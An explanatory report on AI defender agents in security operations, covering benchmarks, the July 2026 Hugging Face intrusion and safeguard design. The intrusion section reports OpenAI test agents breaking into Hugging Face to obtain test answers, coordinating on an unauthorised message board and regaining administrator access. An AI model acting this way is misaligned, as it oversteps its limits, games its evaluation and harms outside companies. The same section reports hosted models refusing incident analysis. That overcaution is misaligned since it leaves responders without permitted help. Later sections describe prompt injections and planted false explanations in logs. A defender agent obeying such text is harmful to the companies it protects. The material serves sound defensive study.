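Language models can compete with such policies. Nie and colleagues report that a defender consisting only of a language model matched the strongest reinforcement-learning agent submitted to CAGE-2, without retraining. This is impressive because the reinforcement-learning agents had trained on that network. But the simulation advances in steps, so a slow defender loses nothing, whereas a live attacker could use the extra seconds.

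Martinez and colleagues consider language models too slow and too risky to use directly in live defence, so they use one only during training. Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite periodically reviews up to 20 recent cases in which the attack spread and recommends an action for each affected machine. The program being trained still chooses its own actions, but it gets a small bonus when it follows a recommendation.

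| CAGE-2 attacker | Training steps | Reinforcement learning alone | With advice during training |
|---|---|---|---|
| B-line | 100,000 | −89.7 | −61.3 |
| B-line | 300,000 | −21.5 | −17.9 |
| Meander | 100,000 | −139.9 | −98.8 |
| Meander | 300,000 | −30.4 | −28.6 |

The advice clearly sped up learning, but most of the advantage disappeared with more training, and the final difference against Meander may be due to chance. In *Large Language Model Integration with Reinforcement Learning to Augment Decision-Making*, Tholl, Rivest and colleagues (2025) also found that guidance sped up learning. Their guided agent earned more than twice the reward early in training and settled on a good policy about 4,500 episodes sooner.

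### How far the tests are from a live network

A recorded log can't show what effect a defender's action would have had. If Gao and colleagues' planner proposes blocking an address, for example, the attacker might have switched to another one, or the block might have stopped the retailer's deliveries. The researchers couldn't observe these effects, so they had to ask a language model whether each action was useful.

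A simulation does react, but only as its designers programmed it to. Rice and colleagues audited CAGE 4, a later challenge in which several agents defend a larger network together. They rewrote the attacker's script so that it gained control of machines faster and spent more of its time doing damage. The scores of the two defenders that other researchers use for comparison fell from −187 to −1,116 (KEEP) and from −136 to −843 (H-MARL). These drops show that a score against one attacker is little help in predicting the losses another could cause. They don't show that the policies had merely memorised the old script, because a more destructive attacker would hurt any defender.

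The scores also depend on how the simulation counts points. CAGE 4 deducts a point every time a defender orders the restoration of a machine, even if the simulator discards the order because the agent is still busy with its previous action. This penalty accounts for 41% of the points KEEP lost, but the challenge's published reward tables omit it. By KEEP's own criterion, only 45.6% of its restorations were correct. That error rate may be tolerable when each restoration loses one point, but the retailer couldn't wipe and rebuild its web servers that freely.

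Chance also affects scores. Two runs of the same policy on the same 100 simulated scenarios differed by as much as 14.9 points, while the top two entries on the CAGE 4 leaderboard were less than five points apart.

Rice and colleagues know of no defender in production that learned its responses through reinforcement learning. Companies still rely on playbooks for automated response. A retailer that wanted to try a planner or a learned policy could first run it in audit mode, as Microsoft does with new detectors, and compare its proposals with what the engineers did. This would show how often it would have interrupted legitimate work, but not whether its responses would have stopped an attacker.

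## What have AI defenders done in real incidents?

Few companies have published enough about a real attack to show what their AI defenders did. Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and datasets, is the main exception. In July 2026, AI agents broke into its production systems. AI helped the company notice the intrusion and work out what had happened, but people seem to have contained it.

### From break-in to recovery

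The intruding agents uploaded a malicious dataset that made Hugging Face's servers reveal credentials and run commands, then used stolen credentials to reach other systems. Hugging Face published *Security incident disclosure* (2026) on 16 July and a longer account, *Anatomy of a Frontier Lab Agent Intrusion* (2026), on 27 July. The clock times below come from noze's summary of the longer account, *Hugging Face publishes the technical timeline of the intrusion*.

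| Date and time (UTC) | Event |
|---|---|
| 9 July, 02:28 | First recorded action, outside Hugging Face's systems |
| 11 July | The agents read files and run commands on Hugging Face's servers |
| 11 July, by 19:53 | They have full control of one server |
| 11 July, 22:43 | A stolen credential gives them administrator access to several groups of servers |
| 13 July, 14:14 | Last recorded action, after the security team cut network access |
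| By 16 July | Hugging Face has replaced the affected credentials and rebuilt the compromised servers |
| 20 July | OpenAI links its own models to the intrusion |

On Thursday 16 July, Hugging Face wrote that it had detected the intrusion "earlier this week". The activity ended on Monday, so Hugging Face probably detected it that day, at most hours before the last recorded action. By then, the agents had been in its systems for about two and a half days and had held administrator access for almost 40 hours.

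Replacing the affected credentials and rebuilding the servers took up to three more days. The disclosure gives no separate dates for the two tasks, so some of the work may have finished much sooner. Hugging Face had also begun replacing other credentials as a precaution.

The agents were busiest on Saturday 11 July, when they carried out 7,677 of their roughly 17,600 recorded actions, about 320 an hour. Hugging Face has since changed its alerts so that serious ones reach a responder within minutes on any day of the week.

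### What AI did, and what people did

Hugging Face uses a language model for triage, and the company credits it with flagging the break-in by connecting several signals. But according to noze, several security tools had raised alerts during the attack that weren't given high enough priority, and nobody connected them in time. SANS adds that each early probe fell below the threshold for escalation. Failed probes are also easy to mistake for background noise, and *Hugging Face drops in-depth hack report, while OpenAI gives us 7 bullets* (Forlini, 2026) reports that most of the attacking agents' actions failed.

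AI was more clearly useful after the attack. Hugging Face ran language-model agents over a log of more than 17,000 events. The agents rebuilt the timeline, listed the credentials the intruders had touched and separated real damage from decoy activity. The company estimates that this took hours instead of days.

The intruders had split, scrambled and compressed their messages, so a simple search of the log found only a quarter of the secrets that the team found after decoding the messages. A company that replaced only the credentials found by the simple search could have left the intruders with many that still worked.

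There is no good evidence that any containment was automatic. OpenAI (2026) credited Hugging Face's "security team and agents" with detecting and stopping the activity. However, Hugging Face's own disclosure credits AI only with detection and analysis, and noze attributes the network cut to the security team. The Cloud Security Alliance, an industry body, lists three parts of the response that worked, and only AI-assisted reconstruction of the timeline depends on AI. The other two were mass replacement of credentials and the use of servers that staff replace instead of repairing.

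Faster containment would probably have helped, even if it hadn't happened within seconds. If an alert at 22:43 on Saturday had brought in an engineer who cut network access within an hour, the agents would have lost more than 38 of their 40 hours of administrator access, though they might still have carried out another 320 actions in that hour. The incident is therefore stronger evidence for connecting alerts and waking someone up than for letting an AI system act alone.

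### The attackers were OpenAI's test agents

OpenAI announced on 21 July that its own models were responsible for the break-in at Hugging Face. It had been testing them on ExploitGym, an evaluation of whether a model can find and exploit software flaws, and had switched off some of the usual safeguards to measure their full ability. The models inferred that Hugging Face might hold the test's answers and broke in to get them.

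Most of the intrusion came from an experimental model that OpenAI had trained to be persistent and never intended to release, according to OpenAI's technical report of 26 August. GPT-5.6 Sol also took part. *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), by two staff members of the evaluation group METR and a contractor from Redwood Research, also attributes the attack to OpenAI's agents, which coordinated it over several days on an unauthorised message board.

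ExploitGym has 898 tasks, 198 of which no model had ever solved, and 93% of the tasks discussed on the message board were among those 198. Persistent agents that couldn't solve their tasks had a reason to keep looking for another way in.

OpenAI had its own chances to stop the agents:

- On 27 June, a monitoring tool detected agents scanning the internal network. Responders traced the activity to the ExploitGym test and to an early version of the message board, but the on-call staff advised that the test could continue.
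- On 5 July, after the agents had overloaded a server that supplied software packages, responders found that someone had taken control of it. They took the server offline, revoked the agents' credentials and began blocking the flaws the agents had used. Security tests resumed on 7 July, and the next day agents found a new way to leave each other messages.
- On 19 July, another alert led to a wider investigation. In the first hours of 20 July, responders shut down six groups of containers the agents had created, disabled 311 repositories they had used for messages and removed 22 administrator accounts.

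The last response came 23 days after the first alert and a week after the Hugging Face intrusion ended. OpenAI acknowledges that some early signals could have led to an earlier response. Stopping the test on 27 June would have ended that run, though the same agents might have broken out in a later one.

The response on 5 July removed the agents' access but left them with the same impossible tasks. It also left key material and code from their activity in a shared cache. On 19 July, agents running on a different experimental model found these files and used them to make themselves administrators again. A defender agent that ends a session should therefore search shared storage for anything that could help the next agent regain access.

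OpenAI and Hugging Face discovered the connection while dealing with stolen credentials. On 20 July, OpenAI asked Hugging Face to replace some credentials that OpenAI had found among the agents' files. Hugging Face replied that it had already replaced two of them while responding to its own break-in.

OpenAI had an AI defender that could have acted automatically, but it wasn't running during the test. The defender is auto-review, a mode in OpenAI's coding product, Codex, that has a second model check tool calls that need extra permissions. The second model can block a risky call or ask the user to confirm it. OpenAI later ran auto-review on recordings from the incident, and it flagged most of the dangerous actions in each session tested.

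Those recordings can't show what the agents would have done if they had been blocked. At least one of them kept trying after network controls blocked it from reaching the internet on 9 July, and it found a way round them through the package server.

### When the hosted models refused to help

Hugging Face first tried to analyse the attack with Claude Opus and Claude Fable, Anthropic models that run on Anthropic's computers. According to Forlini, the models "refused a large part of that work". The team had to submit large volumes of real attack commands and malicious code, and the models' safeguards couldn't distinguish an incident responder from an attacker.

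A single request from a defender can look identical to one from an attacker. Someone who pastes in an attack program and asks how it works may want to clean up after it or to improve it. OpenAI says its safeguards prevent models from pursuing high-risk hacking. For ordinary customers, its systems detect and block potentially dangerous security tasks before they reach the model.

The July intrusion shows why a provider might be cautious, since it happened when OpenAI's models ran with fewer safeguards. In later tests, OpenAI found that the standard instructions and surrounding software from its products could make its models more than 100 times less likely to break into infrastructure during ExploitGym. That result supports safeguards that guide an agent's behaviour, but it doesn't show how much protection comes from refusing to analyse attack logs, the kind of safeguard that obstructed Hugging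 Face. Hugging Face said it wasn't arguing against safety measures on hosted models.

Hugging Face switched to GLM-5.2, an open-weight model from the Chinese company Z.ai that anyone can download and run on their own machines. The team used a compressed version to decode the intruders' messages and build a tool for exploring the log. Running the model in-house also kept the attack data, including credentials, inside the company.

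On 21 July, eight days after the intruders' last recorded action, OpenAI announced that it had added Hugging Face to Trusted Access for Cyber, its programme for giving approved defenders access to its models' security abilities. It has also invited other defenders to apply. SANS argues that a process for requesting exceptions can't replace a fallback model that the team has already tested. Even with approved access, a team would still have to send an outside company a log full of credentials.

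The same problem could disable a defender agent during an attack, even if nobody has planted text to provoke a refusal. Before relying on a hosted model, the furniture retailer could test whether the model finishes analyzing logs from old attacks. The retailer should also make sure that if the model refuses, the alert goes to a person or a second model.

### Agents in a telecom operator's network

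Hugging Face and OpenAI both relied on people for containment. Microsoft's automatic attack disruption can act without them, but its reported 99% precision is an overall figure and doesn't show how any single attack unfolded. A large telecom operator has described in more detail a system whose language-model agents can propose containment and, under strict conditions, have it carried out automatically.

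InfoQ's *Multi-Agent AI for Production Security Operations* describes this system, which monitors ten to twenty components of a 5G core, the central part of a mobile network that registers phones and directs their traffic. The operator is probably Orange, where the article's author, Willem Berroubache, works on 5G core security monitoring. CNCF's *Why cloud native belongs at the heart of agentic AI* (2026) describes what appears to be the same system at Orange Innovation. In June, the system was still "in active development with a rollout underway", so it may not yet have replaced the operator's older tools everywhere.

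An isolation forest first scores how unusual each incoming record is, and only the unusual ones go to the language-model agents. For example, if it flags an unfamiliar pattern of control messages at a component that carries customers' data, a triage agent queries a context agent about what the component does and how many customers depend on it. If the pattern is new, one agent writes a detection rule for it and another proposes a way to contain the possible attack. A reviewer agent then checks both. The process takes a few seconds, compared with 20 minutes for the planner that Gao and colleagues tested.

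The reviewer checks each proposal against a policy written in ordinary code, rather than relying on a language model to judge what is safe. The policy approves the proposal, rejects it or sends it to an analyst with the agents' reasoning attached. In the sample policy, a containment action can run automatically only if it would affect no more than 0.2% of customer traffic, the proposing agent is at least 90% confident and the action is reversible. Some sensitive components always require an analyst.

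By the earlier formula, C / (C + L), a threshold of 90% would make sense if a mistaken containment did nine times as much harm as the attack. Few attacks on a phone network would do so little harm by comparison. But an agent's stated confidence may be much higher than its actual success rate, so the operator has some reason to set a high threshold.

Under the policy, the agent that proposes an action also estimates its own confidence and the share of traffic at risk, so a mistaken or hijacked agent could get a harmful action approved by giving favourable numbers. The article is also inconsistent about actions that exceed the traffic limit, which go to an analyst in the text but are rejected in the sample code. If nobody learns that a containment action was rejected, the attack may continue.

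A separate program checks some approved changes before they take effect. It can reject software from an untrusted source or a network setting that lets in traffic from anywhere. An agent might propose such a setting to make a connection problem go away.

The operator reports that the system cut the average times to detect and respond to an incident by about 40% each. It measured these cuts itself, using its own benchmark and incident records to compare the new system with its previous one on the same types of incident. The published results give only the percentage, which could mean a fall from ten minutes to six or from ten hours to six.

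The agents saved time most clearly in writing detection rules. They produced more than 80, and the staff time needed for each fell from about three hours to 15 minutes. People checked a sample of the rules. The results don't include how many containment actions ran without an analyst or how many of those interrupted legitimate traffic.

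## How can an automated response do harm?

A defender agent can cut off the wrong person, spread a faulty fix, lock out people whom an attacker has framed, or act on false information that an attacker has planted in a log. The telecom operator therefore has good reason to let its agents contain an attack automatically only if the action would affect no more than 0.2% of customer traffic.

### Isolating the wrong person

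Suppose the furniture retailer's checkout fails at 3 a.m. The on-call engineer logs in with an emergency account, opens several configuration files that contain passwords, and restarts services. The defender agent detects a rarely used account reading passwords at night and isolates the engineer's laptop. The isolation works as intended, but the checkout stays down until somebody else takes over.

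Canale (2026), in *Dynamic Reasoning in Next-Gen Detection and Response*, measured how often automated responses disrupted legitimate activity in a simulated company of 200 people. A language model judged alerts from both attacks and harmless events that resembled them. If it called an alert malicious with at least 80% confidence, the system immediately isolated the user or machine. The system took 16 such actions a day, two of them against legitimate activity. Raising the required confidence to 95% reduced the total to 14 a day and the mistakes to 1.3, so the error rate fell only from about 13% to 9%.

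Automatic containment took a median of 8.9 minutes, compared with 28.7 when a person reviewed every alert. But it contained only 17 of the 73 attacks, compared with 32 under human review, partly because the model classified some real attacks as harmless.

A real company would probably see a much worse error rate, because it would face far fewer attacks than the simulated one, which had about 49 a day. If attacks were 100 times rarer and nothing else changed, the system would correctly isolate an attacker about once a week and wrongly isolate someone else twice a day.

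Some detectors also flag an attacker's victims. The one that Canale recommends passes part of the suspicion about any person, device or service on to others linked to it. With a limit of ten false alarms a day, this raised the share of attacks across several systems that it caught from 62% to 81%. But the detector also opened about four cases for each attack it found, one for each person, device or service under suspicion. An analyst can sort through these cases, but a defender agent that isolated everything flagged could cut off an employee whose password the attacker had stolen, along with every service that employee had used.

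### When one block takes down other services

Even an action against the right target can do too much damage if other services depend on that target. Suppose the defender agent finds that someone has stolen the payment service's credential and revokes it. The retailer's web servers can handle 200 requests at a time, and ten customers a second try to pay. Each payment now waits 30 seconds for a reply before it fails. Within 20 seconds, waiting payments take up all 200 requests the servers can handle, and customers who are only browsing sofas get an error page.

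If the web servers stopped waiting after two seconds, pending payments would take up only 20 places and the rest of the shop would stay open. The retailer has to make that change before an attack. The defender agent should also check what depends on a service before cutting it off, as the telecom operator's context agent does.

The failure can then mislead the defender agent, which may take the unusual burst of errors for a second attack and isolate the web servers too. The agent may also lose records it needs. When Canale removed the device inventory, which shows who owns each device, one detector's false alarms rose by 64%. If the defender agent isolated the server that holds this inventory, it would make more mistakes during the incident. One remedy is to suspend further automatic actions and page an engineer whenever errors rise soon after the agent has acted.

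There is no well-documented public case of an AI defender agent causing a large outage. But companies have caused several with ordinary security changes.

### Cloudflare's outage of 5 December 2025

Websites that accounted for about 28% of Cloudflare's web traffic returned errors for 25 minutes on the morning of 5 December 2025. Cloudflare (2025) explains that the trouble began with work on a virtual patch for a critical flaw in React, a popular toolkit for building websites, which had become public that week. Cloudflare's filter held up to 128 KB of each request in memory to check it for attacks, and the company started raising the limit to 1 MB to protect more of its customers.

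During that gradual rollout, engineers noticed that an internal testing tool couldn't handle the larger size. They didn't need the tool at the time, so they turned it off, but they made this second change through a system that updates every server within seconds.

Cloudflare turned the tool off with a kill switch, a control for quickly disabling a rule that causes problems. It had used the switch successfully before, but never on this type of rule. The switch skipped the rule as intended, but a years-old bug made the software on older servers look for the rule's results anyway and fail when it found none.

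The change had reached the whole network by 08:48 UTC, and automatic alerts led Cloudflare to declare an incident at 08:50. Engineers reversed the change at 09:11, and all traffic was back a minute later. If the alerts had triggered the reversal automatically, the outage might have lasted about five minutes.

The 5 December outage was Cloudflare's second such outage in less than three weeks. The first, on 18 November, lasted about two hours and ten minutes and also followed a security change that spread through the entire network. Cloudflare had already planned to release such changes in stages, but hadn't finished the work by the time of the second outage.

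### The CrowdStrike update of July 2024

On 19 July 2024, a faulty security update from CrowdStrike caused more than 8 million Windows computers to crash and restart repeatedly, according to TechTarget's *CrowdStrike details errors that led to mass IT outage*.

CrowdStrike's software runs partly in the Windows kernel, the core of the operating system, where an error can crash the whole computer. The company regularly sends it small files that describe new attack techniques. CrowdStrike's *External Technical Root Cause Analysis* (2024) traces the crash to one type of file that could refer to 21 pieces of information, when the software that read it supplied only 20.

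The first files of this type accepted any value for the 21st item, so the software never tried to read it. These files passed a stress test and worked on customers' machines. The file of 19 July was the first to require a particular value there. CrowdStrike's checking program approved it because the program was also built for a list of 21 items. Customers' computers then tried to read past the end of the list and crashed. Ten days later, about 99% of the affected software was running again.

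CrowdStrike now sends each new file to a small group of machines first, watches for crashes and false alarms, and then widens the release or withdraws the file. Customers can choose when to receive updates. If the July file had gone first to 1% of the machines that crashed, about 80,000 would have failed instead of 8 million. Withdrawing the file quickly would have helped less, because a computer that crashes whenever it starts may not run long enough to receive a fix.

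No AI agent decided on either company's change. Cloudflare's staff followed a standard procedure, and CrowdStrike's engineers write the detection files, which are separate from the AI in the company's software. A defender agent could still fail in the same ways, and it may send out changes faster than anyone notices their effects. If it added a new filter every minute and a fault took three minutes to show, engineers would have to check several changes to find the bad one.

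Releasing a fix in stages leaves most machines exposed during the trial. While the retailer's defender agent tests a new upload filter on two of the 20 web servers, it could switch off uploads on the other 18 to protect them.

Cloudflare is also changing what happens when a configuration file is faulty. Its software will return to a version that worked or let traffic through without scoring it, instead of rejecting every request. This keeps websites open, but an attacker who can break the filter can then get past it. The retailer might accept that risk for its sofa pictures but block all traffic to the page where staff issue refunds when the filter fails.

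### Alarms that an attacker sets off on purpose

Sometimes an attacker provokes a defender agent because its response will do harm. Many websites lock an account after several wrong passwords, so anyone who knows an employee's username can lock that employee out. A defender agent with more powers can do more harm when provoked. If it blocks addresses that send suspicious requests, a visitor on the retailer's office Wi-Fi could send some and get everyone in the building cut off. If it ends the session of anyone who opens a decoy page, an attacker could try to log customers out by tricking their browsers into opening one.

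Nobody seems to have measured how often an AI defender locks out its own users in this way. The closest evidence is in *When AIOps Become "AI Oops"*, in which Pasquini, Kornaropoulos and colleagues tested agents that diagnose faults in websites and propose repairs. In their main test, a monitoring program started the agent whenever a site returned more than 100 errors in a minute. The researchers' attack software had no login or inside knowledge, but it could still cause enough errors to start the agent.

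Authenticating alerts kept out forgeries in Ghifiardi's decoy study, but it wouldn't have prevented this. The real monitoring program sent a correct alert about real errors, and a signature identifies only the program that sent an alert, not whoever caused the activity it reports.

The defender agent can reduce the harm by acting against the source of suspicious requests instead of the account they name. *LLM-enabled Applications Require System-Level Threat Monitoring* (2026) discusses a related problem, in which an attacker sends false reports about whether software works, and proposes looking for a single source that accounts for most of the bad results, such as 90%. If one address produced 90% of the retailer's failed logins, the defender agent should slow requests from that address and leave the 300 employees' accounts alone. An attacker with thousands of addresses could get around this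 check.

Short lockouts don't solve the problem either, because the attacker can renew them. If five wrong passwords lock an account for 15 minutes, the attacker can keep all 300 employees out with 6,000 attempts an hour, or fewer than two a second.

### Text that misleads the defender

A defender agent has to read logs and support tickets, and outsiders write much of what is in them. A website's log may record the address a visitor requested, the name of the visitor's browser and the username typed into the login page. An attacker can put a message to the defender's model in any of these fields.

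Pasquini and colleagues planted false explanations for the errors that had triggered their agents, along with harmful "repairs" such as installing an old program version with known flaws or weakening a security setting. They tested two agent designs, each with GPT-4o and GPT-4.1, on three applications. The agents proposed the attacker's repair in 90% of 180 trials. Another language model judged whether each proposal matched the attacker's repair, and the researchers found no errors in the 20 judgments they checked by hand.

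When the researchers replaced the false explanations with ten standard prompt injections, which openly give the model commands, none succeeded, and the agent recognised the text as malicious about half the time. A false explanation is harder to spot because it appears to help with the agent's task. False explanations also consistently got past three existing prompt-injection detectors.

Pandey and Bhujang (2026), in *Poisoning the Watchtower*, found a similar pattern when GPT-4o mini judged records of attacks. Plain orders to ignore its instructions never made the model label an attack harmless, but false claims to speak for the security team did so 68% of the time when the model had no protection. Across all the types of text and tasks tested, the average success rate was 26.6% without protection and 11.8% with the strongest of three simple defences.

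Summaries were the weakest point. Without protection, text that imitated the log's formatting succeeded in 96% of cases, usually by making the model leave out the attack or play it down. The model rarely called the attack harmless, so a program that checked only for that label would have missed nearly all of these failures. They could also mislead the retailer's on-call engineer, who has just woken up and may read only the summary.

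These models are old, and newer ones do better, though not all of them. *LogJack* (2026) tested eight models on cloud logs that contained planted commands. The models ran the command in anywhere from 0% of trials (Claude Sonnet 4.6) to 86.2% (Llama 3.3 70B). In all five trials of one test, another model, Devstral 2, granted the permissions an attacker requested. Its stated reason was that "the resolution is documented in the logs".

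Canale tested a more persistent attacker against Gemini 4, one of the strongest current models. The attacker added an innocent explanation to a field it controlled, saw only the model's verdict, and tried again if the model didn't dismiss the attack. Gemini 4 dismissed four of 24 attacks on the first attempt and no more in three further attempts. A smaller model, Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite, dismissed 56% of 27 attacks within eight attempts. More than 80% of attempts against either model led it to call the activity malicious, so a defender could treat repeated attempts as evidence of an attack.

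Before these attempts, Gemini 4 had dismissed four of 28 attacks that contained no misleading text, so ordinary mistakes were about as common as successful manipulation. Security staff seem increasingly worried about both. Thurner, Jost and colleagues (2026), in *From Chasing Ghosts to Missed Attacks*, interviewed 25 practitioners from 17 organisations. As these practitioners hand more work to language models, their concern is moving from false alarms to attacks they miss because they trust the model too much. Many brought up prompt injection without being asked.

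### Removing the attacker's words

Pasquini and colleagues also built a defence that keeps outsiders' text away from the agent. Before the agent goes into service, a program sends a unique marker through every form and address it can find on the website. It then searches the logs for the marker to identify which fields an outsider can fill. From then on, it replaces whatever appears in those fields with a label such as "User 12". The same text always gets the same label, so the agent can still detect, for example, that one user caused 50 errors. When the researchers repeated their attacks with this defence in place, none succeeded.

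The defence misses any field that the marker didn't reach. It also suits repair agents better than security agents, because fixing a website rarely requires knowing what a visitor typed, while detecting an attack often depends on what the attacker typed. Without the text of the tool calls, for example, Zavrak's neural network was much worse at finding attacked sessions.

The retailer could divide the work instead. One model, with no power to act, would read the original text and choose its answer from a short list of options, such as "attempted password theft". The defender agent would receive that answer and the labelled log. An attacker might still fool the first model into choosing the wrong option, but couldn't use it to pass a command to the defender agent.

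### Why a misled defender is so dangerous

An attacker who misleads the retailer's order agent can damage only what that agent can reach, such as orders and refunds. A defender agent may have power over every system in the company. It can log people out, cancel passwords, change firewalls and install software. An attacker who controls it may not need to steal an administrator's password.

Attackers can also turn an automated response against the people who run it. Seymour's *Poisoning the SOC* lists several results of hostile text in logs: hidden attacks, pointless investigations, analyses that never finish and tool calls chosen by the attacker. A misled defender agent could add the attacker's address to the list of addresses it must never block, or disable the account of an engineer who is trying to stop the agent. Other security tools may ignore these actions because they come from a trusted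 program.

The agent may even make the attacker's story more convincing. In one trial by Pasquini and colleagues, the misled agent looked up the web server's exact version and added it to the false diagnosis. The attacker hadn't supplied that detail, and an engineer who saw it might reasonably conclude that the agent had investigated properly.

### Which safeguards have evidence behind them

Researchers have tested some of the usual safeguards directly. For others, the evidence comes from outages or doesn't exist yet.

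| Safeguard | Harm it limits | Evidence so far |
|---|---|---|
| Narrow permissions | What a mistaken or misled agent can do | Tests with tool gateways and in Canale's simulation |
| Authenticated alerts | Responses to forged alarms | One small test, by Ghifiardi |
| Time-limited actions | How long a mistaken block lasts | Ghifiardi used them but didn't measure the benefit |
| Caps on how much may change | How far a mistake spreads | Part of the telecom operator's policy, with no published results |
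| Staged release | How far a faulty change spreads | Experience at Cloudflare and CrowdStrike, but no controlled test |
| Automatic rollback | How long a faulty change lasts | Cloudflare's manual reversal worked within about a minute |
| Separate stop control | Any action that gets out of hand | Khan's tests, which found faults in six frameworks' own controls |

The evidence best supports giving agents narrow permissions. In Canale's full system, a fixed program decides which alerts the language model may dismiss, and the most serious ones go to analysts whatever the model concludes. This prevented the model from dismissing 102 of the 127 attacks that the system detected and left the other 25 to its judgment. Gemini 4 missed none of those 25, although it missed four of 23 in a later set of simulations. An attacker who planted innocent explanations failed to hide any of the seven attacks tested.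 Gemini 4 dismissed the targeted alert in two of them, but both had also raised another alert that the attacker couldn't influence.

The test also showed that a limit is weak if it relies on a model's own report of its confidence. The system let a model dismiss an alert only if it reported at least 90% confidence, but a small model that Canale had trained reported 90% every time and lost 15 of the same 25 attacks. The telecom operator's policy has a similar weakness because it relies partly on the agent's own estimates. A limit works better if it depends on something the agent can't misreport, such as a separate program's count of the customers using a service.

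With narrow permissions, the retailer's defender agent could run only its list of tested actions and couldn't create accounts, delete logs or change its own permissions. *Securing and Auditing Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026) describes a similar set-up for agents that manage cloud systems, with limited permissions, isolation and a fixed number of retries. In tests, every run ended in either a change that had passed its checks or a recorded failure.

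A time limit ends a mistaken block even if nobody notices the mistake, but it also lets a real attacker back in. In Canale's simulation, 14 of the 16 daily isolations were correct, and a 15-minute limit would have ended the correct ones too. The defender agent should page an engineer when a block starts and extend it only if there is new evidence, because repeated extensions on the same evidence could keep a mistaken block in place.

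Caps have to limit the combined effect of the defender agent's actions, because a hundred actions that each affect 0.2% of customers could interrupt a fifth of them. An attacker might also use up the cap by provoking harmless alarms before the real attack. When the agent reaches its cap, it should page someone and continue with mild steps, such as slowing a suspicious client, instead of doing nothing.

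Automatic rollback needs a trigger outside the agent, because an agent that has misunderstood an incident may also misjudge whether its repair worked. The retailer could have a separate program restore the previous settings if the number of completed orders falls sharply within five minutes of a change. Rollback can't recover a deleted token or stolen records, so it doesn't justify letting an agent take irreversible actions.

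The stop control has to work when other systems have failed. If the defender agent disables the company's login service by mistake, engineers need another way in to stop the agent. Cloudflare is improving its own emergency access for a similar reason. The retailer also has to decide what happens to existing blocks when the agent is stopped. Lifting them all would unblock any real attackers, so it is safer to prevent new actions and let an engineer review the old ones.

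The control needs strong protection because an attacker would want to use it too. It also needs regular testing with every type of action the defender agent can take. Cloudflare's kill switch had worked many times before the company used it on a rule that the switch couldn't handle.

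## Which actions should wait for a person's approval?

Narrow permissions determine what a defender agent can do. The furniture retailer must also decide which of those actions the agent may take at 2:15 a.m. without asking anyone. Security professionals and vendors hold roughly three positions. In the first, the AI recommends actions and a person takes them. In the second, the AI takes reversible actions from a preapproved list. In the third, the AI acts freely and people review its work afterwards.

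### Recommend, act from a list, or act freely

Dave Chismon of Britain's NCSC wants a human to weigh each action and take responsibility for it. A person often knows things that aren't in the logs. A security manager interviewed by Thurner and colleagues described a language model that kept flagging the company's nightly backups, because large encrypted transfers at night look like data theft. An engineer would recognise the backups, but an agent with the power to isolate machines might cut off the backup server every night.

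Microsoft's automatic attack disruption and the telecom operator's containment policy both follow the second position. Microsoft has a commercial interest in the idea because it sells its system. Ghifiardi, an independent researcher, also recommended narrow, reversible responses after testing decoys. People still make the decision under this approach, but in advance, when they have time to test each action. Saul (2026), who heads the team at AWS that helps customers respond to incidents, tells companies to work out beforehand what they can isolate without breaking production and what they would lose by doing nothing. AWS is also a vendor, but companies need those answers whether a person or an AI system carries out the isolation.

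Aubley (2026) advocates the third position in *Autonomous AI Defense*, subtitled with a call to take AI "off the leash". The NCSC's planned Cyber Shield would come close to this position, despite Chismon's doubts. The best argument for it is that a list covers only the attacks its writers foresaw, so a fast attack may need an unlisted response long before anyone can approve one. But reviewing the agent's actions the next morning can't restore a deleted token or recover a lost day of orders.

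### What security staff told researchers

Thurner and colleagues interviewed seven analysts, nine engineers, three people who test their own company's defences by attacking them, and six managers or security chiefs. The interviews ran from January 2025 to April 2026 and averaged 79 minutes.

Participants already used language models, mostly for reading and writing tasks such as summarising threat news, writing incident reports, training new staff and turning plain English into log searches. One team had a model examine more than 300 emails that had slipped past its spam filters, and was pleasantly surprised by the results. A security chief at a company with more than 150,000 employees had gone further and automated parts of incident response, such as sorting alerts about "impossible travel", when one account logs in from two distant places within too short a time. Sorting alerts gives a model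 much less control than letting it shut down a server.

One analyst considered automated responses too risky. Another thought responding late was more dangerous, and said that "if an account is accidentally locked, it's not a big deal" because an administrator can unlock it the next day. The security chiefs said they had to automate because of the number of alerts. Most participants wanted a person to check the model's output, and only a minority would trust it to decide alone.

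Some of this disagreement may come from people imagining different actions. The analyst who favoured speed was talking about a locked account, while the manager with the backup problem worried about blocking a business partner's domain or isolating a critical server. Someone could consistently want the first to be automated and the other two to need approval.

A majority also wanted models to lean towards false positives and leave the final check to people. That makes sense under the first position, but if the model could lock accounts by itself, the same setting would lock out more employees.

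The participants were volunteers with experience of language models, and most worked in western Europe. Their opinions also partly reflect models that have since been replaced.

### Do approvers catch mistakes?

Approval protects the retailer only if the approver might say no. The manager with the backup problem warned that people who see a model get things right will skip one review, then another, until the model is making the decisions without anyone noticing. A few participants admitted that they didn't always check a model's output. Participants blamed over-reliance on time pressure, exhaustion and inexperience, among other things. They also said analysts feel less personally accountable when they share a decision with an AI system.

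Asking the agent to explain itself may not help much. One engineer pointed out that a model can give plausible reasons for a wrong answer, and some participants feared that explanations would make people more likely to trust errors.

These accounts show how approval can become a habit, but they can't show how often a hurried approver lets a mistake through. Thurner and colleagues propose an experiment in which senior and junior analysts would sort alerts under time pressure, with and without a model's help, while researchers varied the model's explanations. The retailer could run its own simple test by occasionally sending its on-call engineers a proposal it knows is wrong, with the action disabled in case someone approves it.

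Waiting for even a careful approver may cost more than the mistakes they prevent. Suppose, as in the earlier example, that shutting down the customer database by mistake costs $20,000 and a real theft costs $10,000 a minute. If the probability of an attack is 47%, an approver who blocks every mistaken shutdown and no correct ones saves an average of 0.53 × $20,000 = $10,600. Each minute of waiting costs an average of 0.47 × $10,000 = $4,700. Waiting is worthwhile only if approval comes within about two and a quarter minutes.

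| Probability of an attack | Longest worthwhile wait, if the approver catches every mistake | If the approver catches half |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | 38 minutes | 19 minutes |
| 47% | 2.3 minutes | 1.1 minutes |

Approval is most useful for disruptive actions based on weak evidence. When the evidence is strong and the loss is growing quickly, few on-call engineers could answer in time. Asking rarely also helps. At five minutes each, five requests a day would take an engineer 25 minutes, but 100 would take more than eight hours, and the engineer would be strongly tempted to approve them without reading.

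### What official guidance asks for

On 1 May 2026, CISA (2026) announced *Careful Adoption of Agentic AI Services*, joint guidance from six agencies in the US, Australia, Canada, New Zealand and Britain. The guidance covers AI agents in general, and much of it supports the first position. ASD's ACSC, the Australian agency among the six, and its partners advise organisations to use agents only for low-risk, non-sensitive tasks, a description that hardly fits the work of a defender agent that can lock employees out.

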